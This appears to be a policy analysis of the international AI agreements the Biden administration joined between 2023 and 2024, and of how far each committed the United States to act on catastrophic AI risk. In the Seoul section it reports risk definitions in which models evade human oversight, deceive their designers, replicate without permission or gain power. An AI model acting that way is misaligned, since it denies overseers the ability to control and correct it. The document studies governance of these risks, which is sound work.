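# How much the Biden administration's international AI agreements committed the United States to on catastrophic risk

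## What the United States signed, and how to tell a commitment from an endorsement

Between February 2023 and November 2024, the Biden administration joined or launched several international statements, agreements and talks on artificial intelligence. Its partners ranged from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to all members of the United Nations, and included China. Some of the texts mentioned mass harm from the most capable AI systems, while others were mainly about development, human rights and trustworthy technology.

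*Frontier AI* means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models existing at the time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, while a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. The threshold rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 would not count now. Governments officially adopted the term at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses a similar definition but also includes narrow systems with comparably harmful capabilities.

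*Catastrophic risk* means the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass-casualty weapons made with AI help or the loss of human control over AI systems. *Near-term harms* are those that existing systems already cause or could soon cause, such as bias, fraud, disinformation and loss of privacy. A government can address one and neglect the other. Diplomats often mention both in neighbouring sentences, or use phrases like "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without specifying any danger.

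People disagree about whether this record committed the United States to anything on catastrophic risk. Those who think it did can point out that the United States signed a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" at Bletchley and then founded a government institute for testing advanced models. On that view, the new administration abandoned a commitment in 2025. Sceptics answer that the United States mostly approved voluntary measures and language about near-term harms, so there was little to abandon. Both sides can cite the Bletchley Declaration, where the sentence on catastrophic harm comes one paragraph after a list that includes transparency, fairness, privacy and data protection, all of which the signatories called "critically important".

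Some of this disagreement is about the word "commit". A commitment, in the useful sense, is a named actor's promise to do something specific enough that others can later check whether it was done. An endorsement is approval of a principle or aim, without a promise to do anything specific about it. For example, a government makes a commitment if it promises to test every model above a given size before release, starting in June, but it makes only an endorsement if it declares, even sincerely, that AI should be safe.

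### The record, by date

| Date | Text or event | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | Non-binding US declaration; other states endorsed it from November 2023 | Military AI |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 code of conduct (Hiroshima AI Process) | Voluntary code for companies and other developers | Advanced AI systems |
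| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Non-binding declaration by 28 countries and the European Union | Frontier AI, among other things |
| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 | Non-binding consensus resolution | AI for sustainable development |
| 1 April 2024 | US–UK testing agreement | Memorandum between two governments | Tests of advanced models |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks with China | One meeting, no joint text | AI risk and governance |
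| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, its annex on safety science, and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Non-binding declarations | AI safety, including severe risks |
| 5 September 2024 | US signature of the Council of Europe treaty on AI (text adopted 17 May) | Treaty | Human rights, democracy, rule of law |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Non-binding UN text | Digital development and AI governance |
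| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | Political statement by two presidents | Human control over nuclear weapons |
| 20 November 2024 | Launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Forum of government institutes | Testing and safety science |

These were only the more prominent items. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) logs American AI diplomacy over roughly the same period. Alongside the Geneva talks and the Seoul texts, it lists a strategic dialogue with Slovenia, a joint statement with Costa Rica at a workshop on 5G networks, and a declaration by G7 transport ministers in Milan. The administration was active, but a treaty, a meeting without a communiqué and a code written for companies are very different things, and counting them doesn't show how much any of them required.

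### Obligation, precision, delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), an international-relations paper, compares international arrangements on three dimensions. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

*Obligation* is the extent to which a rule legally binds a state, so that others may judge its behaviour by the rules and procedures of international law. It ranges from an unconditional duty, in language that shows an intent to be bound, to an explicit statement that the parties do not intend to be bound. Duties to "endeavour" to do something and treaties with escape clauses fall in between. If a state breaks a binding agreement, an injured party can make a legal claim, but if it ignores a non-binding one, the others can only complain and apply political pressure.

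*Precision* is the extent to which a rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly." Domestic law works well with vague rules like the second because courts work out over time what recklessness is. States seldom have a court to do this for the rules between them, so, as Abbott and colleagues point out, the governments whose conduct is in question usually interpret the vague norm themselves. At the lowest level of precision on their scale, it is impossible to determine whether conduct complies.

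*Delegation* is the extent to which the parties give someone else authority to interpret the rules, carry them out or settle disputes. A court with binding jurisdiction involves the most delegation. Bodies that monitor and publish involve much less, and forums for negotiation involve less still.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was binding and quite precise but delegated almost nothing. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security and human rights, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. Abbott and colleagues put the G7 in the bottom row of their classification, low on all three, alongside spheres of influence and the balance of power. They were rating the G7 as an institution, and its governments can still write a more precise text than usual.

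A treaty can be legally binding and still require little. The parties to the UN climate convention took on a binding duty to limit emissions, but it applied only after each had considered its own priorities and circumstances. To know what a signature commits a country to, one has to read the treaty's verbs. Under a State Department rule of thumb, which Abbott and colleagues cite from its manual, a very general undertaking with no criteria for performance often means that the parties did not intend to be legally bound. A precise rule can also demand less than a vague one. A driver who normally does 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

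Non-binding declarations can also be useful, by shaping what governments expect of one another and making stricter agreements easier to reach later. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a convention that was binding but mostly encouraged action rather than requiring it. Two years later, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed rules. Those who defend the Biden record as a first step can cite this precedent, but it is imperfect because the ozone negotiators started from a treaty and the Biden administration had less than fifteen months left in office after Bletchley.

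### Five questions

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left two matters out of their scale: what a rule is about, and whether anyone obeys it. They had a good reason. If compliance were part of the definition, nobody could ask whether legal form improves compliance. A judgement on what Washington promised needs both matters back in, which gives five questions to put to each text:

1. Does it concern catastrophic risk, as opposed to near-term harms or trustworthiness in general?
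2. Does it bind the US government to an act?
3. Is the act specific, and does it have a date?
4. Does anyone check?
5. Did the government do it?

The middle three questions are looser versions of obligation, precision and delegation. Almost every row of the table would fail a strict test of legal obligation, so political promises count too, with their lower standing noted. The promise must still be the government's own, so a call for companies to test their models does not count. Precision includes a date because a government can put off an undated promise forever without breaking it. No court would hear a case about the Seoul Declaration, so the delegation question is whether some body has the job of checking whether governments keep their promises, or whether that is left to journalists and academics.

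A "yes" to the last question means little unless the answer to the third is also "yes." The G20, the forum of the world's largest economies, provided a clear example.

### A promise that nobody could break

At their New Delhi summit in September 2023, the G20 leaders pledged to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI" to secure its benefits and reduce its risks. The G20 Research Group, a monitoring project at the University of Toronto, checked whether each member had done so over the following thirteen months. It scores full compliance as +1, partial compliance as 0 and no compliance as −1. Raina and Batra report a score of +1 for all twenty members the group assessed, including Russia and China.

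The scoring rules produced this result. A member had to promote cooperation and also further discussions on governance. The analysts treated "further" as a synonym for "promote", which could mean supporting an old effort as well as a new one, and a verbal affirmation could count. Because discussing international governance is itself a form of cooperation, a single discussion of it could meet both requirements. The first evidence listed for Argentina is a seminar on web accessibility that it helped to organise, where one panel, which included Argentine and Colombian officials, discussed AI and people with disabilities. A government would have scored −1 only if it had spent more than a year without promoting international cooperation on AI in any way.

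The score means very little, though that is not the analysts' fault. They read the pledge literally and looked for what it required, which was conversation. The five questions show how little the pledge contained. The leaders mentioned "risks" but no catastrophic one, and they agreed to work together without naming an act or a date. The Toronto group checked compliance on its own initiative, with no authority from the G20, and found that every member had complied. Only inaction earned a −1, so a member could not lose marks by acting against the pledge, and the score could not have detected a reversal.

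Raina and Batra give the United States a single mark that covers both the Geneva talks and Seoul texts, which at least came close to the subject of catastrophic risk, and statements on transport and labour. A reader who saw only the mark could not tell whether the government was worried about biological weapons or job advertisements.

### Who earned the 2024 mark?

The G7 Research Group, also at Toronto, set a somewhat harder test for a pledge from the June 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, where leaders promised to try to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities" in working life. Full marks required at least four "strong" actions, such as funding training programmes or research on how AI will change jobs. Attending meetings and expressing support counted as weak actions. Cancelling a relevant programme could count as contradicting the pledge and lower the score to −1. The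 *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gives full marks to seven of the eight members, including the United States, and a partial score to France.

The final report covers 15 June 2024 to 15 May 2025, a period that includes the handover from Biden to Donald Trump on 20 January 2025. Of the 32 American actions it lists, 28 date from before the handover. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2025), which covers only the months up to 20 December 2024, already gives the United States a score of +1, so the Biden administration earned that score.

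The Trump administration contributed to the +1 score mostly by not losing it. Its four listed actions include an April 2025 order on AI education and apprenticeships, which the analysts clearly counted in its favour, the repeal of Biden's main executive order on AI, and the withdrawal of a memorandum on how federal agencies use AI. The analysts noted that the United States had "begun to repeal" some of its earlier actions. They judged that the deregulation raised concerns but did not directly undermine equal opportunities at work, and they left the score unchanged. That is a defensible reading of a promise about work, but it means the same +1 covers two administrations that disagreed about a great deal.

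The 28 earlier actions Rudolph and MacKellar list include the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a multinational exercise in testing models, agreements with two AI developers to test their new models, and a government taskforce on the national-security risks of AI. None of these has much to do with inclusiveness in the workplace, so they are weak evidence about the Apulia pledge. Several have a good deal to do with catastrophic risk and belong instead in an assessment of American policy on dangerous capabilities. A compliance score measures only compliance with a particular pledge, so no G7 or G20 score from these years can stand in for a finding on catastrophic risk unless the pledge was about that.

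### What a stronger promise would have looked like

More exact wording was available at the time. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Andrea Miotti, who worked at the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, published *Taking control*, a set of proposals for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. It included sample wording that governments could adopt and, next to each sample, an act that would give it effect:

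| Proposal | Wording for governments | Act to go with it |
|---|---|---|
| A multinational consortium on artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level) | Commit to an international institution with the exclusive mandate for critical frontier AI research | The UK announces another summit in three months, where leaders present a treaty |
| A cap on computing power | Agree to limit the computing power available for large-scale, dangerous AI development, and revise the limit over time | The UK sets a threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, and rallies transatlantic allies behind it |
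| Proof of safety | Endorse the principle that companies should demonstrate safety before they develop and deploy a system | The UK lists properties that developers must demonstrate, and a government taskforce could check before each critical experiment and release |

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. Their number is a rough measure of the model's scale. Miotti estimated that 10^24 FLOP was around the size of ChatGPT. Only the consortium would be allowed to build models above that limit. A company building a model between that limit and a lower "danger threshold" would have to satisfy a regulator that its system was safe enough. Projects below the danger threshold, the great majority, could go on as before.

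The cap does well on the five questions. It concerns catastrophic risk, it sets a number that an inspector could compare with a training run, and the consortium would enforce it. Miotti also suggested a timetable that anyone could have checked a year later. The United States or the United Kingdom would impose a national cap, a second summit six months after Bletchley would receive a draft treaty, and most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve months.

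Even so, the samples are uneven. The one on proof of safety is worded as an endorsement, and the commitment appears only in the column of acts beside it. The one on computing power gives no figure, which also appears only in that column. Most of those acts fall to Britain as host of the summit, although Miotti thought American leadership especially important because companies in the United States were building the most advanced systems. A president could have signed all three samples as written without committing the United States to much.

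Miotti was equally firm that AI companies' own safety policies should not pass for commitments. Some companies had begun to publish policies under which they would test their models for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards as needed. Miotti objected that the company alone would decide how much risk to accept, that nobody could enforce the policy, that the company could set it aside if it judged a competitor more dangerous, and that the company did not have to say what it would do if it found that a model could, for instance, help develop biological weapons. Most of these objections concern precision and delegation.

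Washington may not have been able to agree to such terms in 2023. A cap at the size of ChatGPT would have barred companies from building anything much larger than a product already on the market. Miotti conceded that experts did not know how to demonstrate safety in the required sense, so requiring proof would have amounted to a ban until someone worked out how. Abbott and colleagues observe that governments tend to choose soft forms of agreement where norms are contested and states guard their autonomy, and both conditions held for AI in the autumn of 2023. The proposals are still useful as a measure of specificity, whatever their prospects or merits.

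Before the Bletchley summit, Miotti also graded its possible results. An "adequate" result required all attendees to acknowledge that continued frontier development posed an extinction risk, and to agree in principle on rapid measures to limit it. An "insufficient" one would endorse voluntary measures and leave companies to govern themselves. The Bletchley Declaration falls short of "adequate". Its signatories acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm without mentioning extinction, assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and set no limit on what anyone could build. They resolved to cooperate, to support research and to act "as appropriate". The only future event they dated was their next meeting, in 2024, which they said they looked forward to but did not promise to hold.

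## How the declarations described catastrophic risk

The Bletchley Declaration used the word "catastrophic" once, near the end of a paragraph on frontier models, where it warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The preceding sentences explained that "substantial risks" might arise if people deliberately misused a model, or failed to control one whose behaviour did not match their intentions (a failure of *alignment*). The signatories said the models' capabilities were hard to predict because nobody fully understood them. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier models making disinformation worse.

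This is a fair description of the danger for a single diplomatic paragraph. It covers which models worried the signatories, how harm might come about, and in which fields. It leaves out how much harm would count as catastrophic, how likely it was, how soon it might happen, and what capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release, so a government could sign it while believing that the probability of catastrophe was tiny.

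The signatories also asked for different things on near-term and catastrophic harms. They affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing" the listed issues, which run from human rights to data protection. For frontier risks, they affirmed that it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of actions to address them. The wording is stronger for catastrophic risk, but it
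 calls only for study. Studying the risks first was reasonable for governments that had only recently begun to look at the subject, though it put off any decision about what to do.

The 2023 Bletchley Declaration runs to about 1,130 words, and a little under half of them concern frontier AI. The word "frontier" occurs eight times, in six of the ten paragraphs. The rest deals with AI in daily life, development, and cooperation in general. The frontier passages also contained most of what was new. *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a workshop paper on policy and technology by Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), reviewed the issues that the signatories called critically important. All of them except manipulated or deceptive content had already appeared in earlier agreements, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

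### Whom each verb binds

| Wording | Who would act | What they would do | Frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "resolve to work together" | Governments | Cooperate on the "broad range" of AI risks through existing forums | No |
| "should consider" | Governments | Weigh a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation | No |
| "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | Governments | Identify and understand frontier risks and, "as appropriate", act | Yes |
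| "our agenda … will focus on" | Governments | Build a shared scientific understanding, and each build its own risk-based policies | Yes |
| "resolve to support" | Governments | Back an international network of research on frontier safety | Yes |
| "resolve to sustain" | Governments | Keep up a global dialogue, and continue safety research | Partly |
| "affirm" a "particularly strong responsibility" | Developers | Ensure that their systems are safe, including through testing | Yes |
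| "encourage" | "All relevant actors" | Be open and accountable about how they plan to handle harmful capabilities | Yes |

The governments themselves agreed mostly to talk, study and support research. They placed the main responsibility for making frontier models safe on developers, who did not sign the declaration.

The agenda item on risk-based policies comes closest to requiring governments to act on the risk. Each country would build policies "to ensure safety", including suitable ways of evaluating models, tools for testing them, and more expertise in the public sector. But the signatories wrote only that their agenda "will focus on" this, allowed for differences in national circumstances and law, and gave no date. The United States could also claim to have taken real steps already, because President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley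 summit opened. Christodorescu and colleagues write that the order set up a regime for monitoring the development of advanced models and directed significant resources to evaluating their emerging capabilities and risks.

The declaration uses "resolve" four times and never uses "commit". The UK Government, which hosted the summit, later described the declaration as a commitment. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the declaration had "committed countries to further collaborate" on a shared understanding of the risks. When New Zealand signed in October 2024, the UK Government noted that it had "joined the commitment". On the five questions from the previous section, the answer is clearly yes for the declaration's subject and weakly yes for whether it binds governments to do something. The answer is no for specificity and for checking, so there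 is very little basis for judging whether anyone complied.

The chair's summary of the summit lists eight "more ambitious" topics that participants raised but left for later meetings. One was the principle that developers must prove a model safe before they deploy it, and that it should be presumed dangerous until they do. Miotti had proposed something similar a few weeks earlier. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Others suggested that governments should test models early in training, or that AI used in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. The summary doesn't attribute any of these ideas to a particular delegation, so it doesn't show whether American officials argued for them, argued against them or took no position.

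### Seoul without the catastrophe

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which was mostly a follow-up meeting, leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). Safety was now one of three "inter-related goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity. The leaders mentioned a "broad range of risks" without describing any of them. In their one sentence on frontier AI, they recognised the "particular responsibility" of the organisations that develop and deploy it and said that they "note" a set of safety pledges by companies, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging that the pledges exist.

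The annex, on the science of AI safety, is more practical. The leaders expressed a "shared intent" to take steps towards a common scientific understanding. Those steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating evaluations together. This work is useful for addressing catastrophic risk, but a government could do all of it while focusing only on other harms, such as chatbots giving bad medical advice.

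The day after the leaders met in Seoul, ministers issued a separate statement on "severe risks", which was much more specific about the danger than the leaders' text. Governments had not lost interest in catastrophic risk within seven months, although the leaders' text alone would suggest they had.

### What the United States asked of the General Assembly

The UN resolution is better evidence of American intentions, because the United States led it. The United States and 54 other states put forward the draft on 11 March 2024. According to AP's *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts* (2024), it had 123 co-sponsors when the General Assembly adopted it without a vote ten days later.

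In the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), "safe, secure and trustworthy" refers only to systems "in the non-military domain". According to the preamble, badly designed or malicious AI could hold back development, widen digital divides, entrench inequality and bias, lead to discrimination, undermine information integrity and weaken human rights, including privacy. The list of risks ends with "the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". The resolution names no catastrophic harm. This last phrase comes closest, but it is broad enough to cover both telephone scams and an engineered pandemic.

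The assembly began two operative paragraphs with "resolves", one on bridging digital divides and the other on promoting trustworthy AI to speed up development. Its firmest demand is that member states "refrain from or cease the use of" systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. This is more definite than any instruction in the Bletchley Declaration, though both are non-binding. On testing, the assembly only encouraged states, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities, to promote measures for identifying and reducing risks before deployment. A government could apply that clause to frontier models, but nothing in the resolution specifically calls for this.

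### A compact with two promises that could be checked

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The compact, too, leaves out military matters. Near the beginning, the leaders recognised that new technologies were creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". That passage covers all digital technology. In the chapter on AI, the risks are to "sustainable development and the well-being and rights of individuals".

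This text often uses the verb "commit". For example, governments committed to connect the remaining 2.6 billion people to the internet by 2030. The AI chapter contains two commitments, to set up an independent scientific panel on AI within the UN and to start a global dialogue on AI governance. Neither has a deadline, but anyone can check whether the panel has been set up.

The General Assembly followed through on 26 August 2025 by adopting terms of reference for the scientific panel and the dialogue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The dialogue held its first session in Geneva in the summer of 2026 and drew on the panel's first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of the terms, limited both bodies to the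 non-military domain. The panel may well assess catastrophic risks, since its remit includes "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", but the Compact does not require it to.

The Compact describes the danger more vaguely than the Bletchley Declaration but makes firmer promises. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* describes how negotiators made much of the text vaguer in successive revisions to secure a broad consensus. Nearly every government can be persuaded to set up a committee much more easily than to agree on which risks are catastrophic.

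### Counting the words

The table counts words in the main text of each document, excluding titles, headings and footnotes. For the Compact, it covers only the chapter on AI.

| Kind of wording | Word | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration and annex | UN resolution 78/265 | Global Digital Compact, AI chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | "frontier" | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
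| Catastrophic | "misuse" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Near-term | "bias", "biased" | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Near-term | "privacy" | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Near-term | "human rights" | 3 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Trustworthiness | "trustworthy" | 2 | 3 | 21 | 2 |
| Trustworthiness | "inclusive", "inclusively", "inclusivity" | 6 | 5 | 16 | 3 |

These counts are crude. The UN resolution is more than twice as long as the Bletchley Declaration, which explains some of its higher counts but not its 21 uses of "trustworthy" against Bletchley's two. Some words also change meaning between texts and so belong in different rows. In the Bletchley Declaration, "misuse" means the misuse of frontier models, and the text mentions biotechnology two sentences later. The UN resolution uses the word once in a clause about reporting problems after a system is in use and once in a clause about discrimination. One of the two uses of "frontier"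 at Seoul is in the title of the companies' pledges.

Even so, the difference is too large to be explained by the counting method. Of the four texts, only the Bletchley Declaration describes any kind of catastrophe. None of the counted passages uses the words "existential" or "severe", though the US vice president had used "existential" six times in 15 minutes.

### What Kamala Harris called existential

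On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI at the American embassy in London (Harris (2023), *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). The first dangers she described were catastrophic ones, including cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Harris said people called these the "existential threats of AI" because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She called the threats profound and said they demanded global action.

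Harris then said that other threats, which were already causing harm, "also feel existential" to many people. She gave four examples: a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison, and a flood of disinformation leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction. After each, she asked whether the harm was not existential, in turn for the man, the woman, the father's family and democracy. She concluded that the definition of AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

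In the debate about AI, "existential" meant a danger to the existence of humanity, as Harris had just said. Her broader use of the word is fair in ordinary speech, since losing one's health cover can be a matter of life and death. But once the word also covers a wrongful arrest, it no longer refers specifically to the risks that the British had called their summit to discuss. Harris did not deny those risks, but she did not rank them against the others either, which makes the speech harder to interpret.

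News reports focused on different parts of Harris's speech. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) quoted the lines on cyberattacks and bioweapons. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum' of AI* opened with the point that concern about AI safety had to go beyond "existential" fears.

The policies in the speech covered the same range. Harris announced a US institute that would write standards for testing models, and said developers would have to submit their safety test results to the government. Both matter for catastrophic risk. She also promised tools to help people recognise AI-generated content and a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. The only sum she mentioned was $200 million from ten philanthropies to protect workers' rights, prevent discrimination, and support transparency,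 innovation in the public interest and international rules.

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, used the word "existential" in much the same way four months later. In a speech introducing the resolution, quoted in SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*, she said that AI "poses existential, universal challenges" and gave the example of deepfakes that could undercut political debate. The week before, in UNifeed's *UN / Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she had given a different reason for the resolution, which was to spread the benefits of AI to countries "at all levels of development".

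The most serious description of danger comes from a summit that Britain convened, and the resolution that the United States led through the UN General Assembly contains nothing like it. The two texts had different purposes, so this doesn't necessarily mean that catastrophic risk was mainly a British concern. The General Assembly has 193 members, most of them developing countries, and the resolution was about sustainable development from its title onwards. American diplomats who wanted every member's support had good reason to leave out frontier models, which hardly any of those countries were building. Biden's executive order, which didn't need any foreign government's agreement, dealt directly with chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

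The better explanation is that the administration took catastrophic risk seriously as one of many concerns, and emphasised whichever concerns suited the audience. After the embassy speech, an American promise to cooperate on "AI safety" could therefore refer to bioweapons, biased facial recognition or both, and only its details would show which.

### Is it worth anything to describe a risk?

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, call the Bletchley Declaration the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The two rival governments accepted the same account of misuse and loss of control, so later negotiators would not have to begin by arguing over whether the danger was real.

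Chinese and Western experts, speaking for themselves in unofficial meetings, gave stronger warnings than the US and Chinese governments were willing to endorse in the Bletchley Declaration. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) sets the declaration's wording beside statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, one of which warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

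China is not listed as a signatory to either the leaders' or the ministers' text from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), but the shared description of risk has lasted. In early 2026, China Daily, a state newspaper, still reported that the Bletchley signatories had recognised "potential catastrophic AI risks".

On the day the Bletchley Declaration came out, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, called the breadth of agreement "tremendously heartening" but said that the test would be cooperation on concrete steps (*Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, 2023). He hoped that the next summit would produce a consensus on international standards and monitoring. The Seoul leaders' declaration did not meet that test, because its signatories intended to "promote the development and adoption" of standards but did not agree on any.

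Summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi followed. A summit gives governments a deadline, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the United States issued its executive order just before Bletchley. The order would surely have come anyway, perhaps a little later. The later summits moved away from the subject of the first, and the title changed from AI Safety Summit to AI Seoul Summit, AI Action Summit and AI Impact Summit. The French hosts organised theirs around public goods, work, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security", so frontier safety was only part of one theme out of five.

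The scientific report is a more solid result. On the second day at Bletchley, the participating countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An interim version came out at the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, lists that edition's expert panel, whose members were nominated by 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD. China's nominee was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

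The wording that governments agreed in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration still influences what the International AI Safety Report covers. The second edition, the work of over a hundred experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and quotes the declaration's sentence about "particular safety risks" when explaining that focus. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, and keeps biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

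Much of the credit for the report belongs to Britain, though. The British government commissioned it, and Britain's AI institute still provides part of the secretariat. Other countries "welcomed" the initiative. Britain could have paid for a scientific report without any declaration, and it had published its own paper on frontier risks a week before the summit. Bletchley added the involvement of other governments, which makes it harder for any of them to dismiss the findings as one country's opinion.

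The report does not oblige anyone to act on it either. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and they observe that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise describes the summit texts as "voluntary outcomes". A government that accepted all of the Bletchley paragraph on frontier risk could truthfully say it was deepening its understanding without passing a law or testing a model.

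The description was therefore useful to governments and scientists who were willing to use it. It gave the British grounds for asking others to help with the report, and it gave the report a subject. But it could not stop a government from leaving. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, published in 2026, whose backers include China. In the Seoul annex of May 2024, the United States had affirmed its "intention" to promote assessments "such as the International AI Safety Report" and to let them guide its policies, "where appropriate". Nobody could show that it had broken a promise, because the annex let each government decide what was appropriate.

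## The Seoul pledge to define severe-risk thresholds

Among the Biden administration's international AI agreements, the ministers' statement from Seoul is the strongest candidate for a concrete commitment on catastrophic risk. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, and a representative of the European Union agreed to it on 22 May 2024. They named two dangers, accepted a role in working out when a model becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards, and set a target date for that work. China, which did not sign, took part in the day's discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

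The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) refers to "severe" rather than catastrophic risks. In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognised a role for governments in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and an "increasing role" in promoting outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. They also acknowledged a role, shared with companies, academics and others, in identifying thresholds at which the risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". This was a real step beyond the Bletchley Declaration, but recognising these roles did not commit governments to performing them.

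Under paragraph 1.3, a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. A model that only repeated a textbook would presumably not count, but the ministers didn't say how much help is meaningful, which a threshold would have to specify. Their wording covers terrorist groups but not governments' own weapons programmes. It also leaves out cyberattacks, which had worried the Bletchley signatories.

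Paragraph 1.4 deals with loss of control, where the severe risk comes from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do when a tester asks, so a test of capability alone could miss it. The ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models", which is firm language for a diplomatic text.

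Western and Chinese scientists had already proposed something stricter, a set of five "red lines", at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces them. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. The ministers took up replication, weapons and deception two months later. But while the scientists wrote that no system "should" do these things, the ministers wrote that a system able to do them "could" pose a severe risk. In the paragraph numbered W3, the ministers put off turning that description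 into a rule.

### What W3 promised

The W in W3 stands for "Way Forward", the closing part of the statement. Nearly every phrase in W3's key sentence leaves something open.

| Words | What they settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "We" | All 28 signatories share the task | Who convenes the others and writes the first draft |
| "plan to collaborate" | They intend to work on it | Whether they must, and what happens if plans change |
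| "with the private sector, civil society and academia" | Who else takes part | Whether the governments have to agree among themselves |
| "to identify thresholds" | One product is a level of risk | Whether any government will adopt or enforce it |
| "severe absent appropriate mitigations" | The threshold applies to a model before safeguards | How bad "severe" is, and what a developer must do above the line |
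| "to define … capabilities that could pose severe risks" | The other product is a set of capabilities | How anyone would measure them |
| "with the ambition of developing proposals" | They hope to have something in writing | Whether having nothing would count as a failure |
| "for consideration" | Somebody will read the proposals | Who, and whether they will decide anything |
| "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France" | A date, which turned out to be 10 February 2025 | Whether the proposals had only to exist by then or whether governments also had to have considered them |

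In the phrase "plan to collaborate," the planned act is working together, so a government that attended a few workshops on thresholds could say it had carried out the plan. The phrase "with the ambition of" makes the deadline something the ministers hoped to meet rather than part of the plan, so missing it would break no promise.

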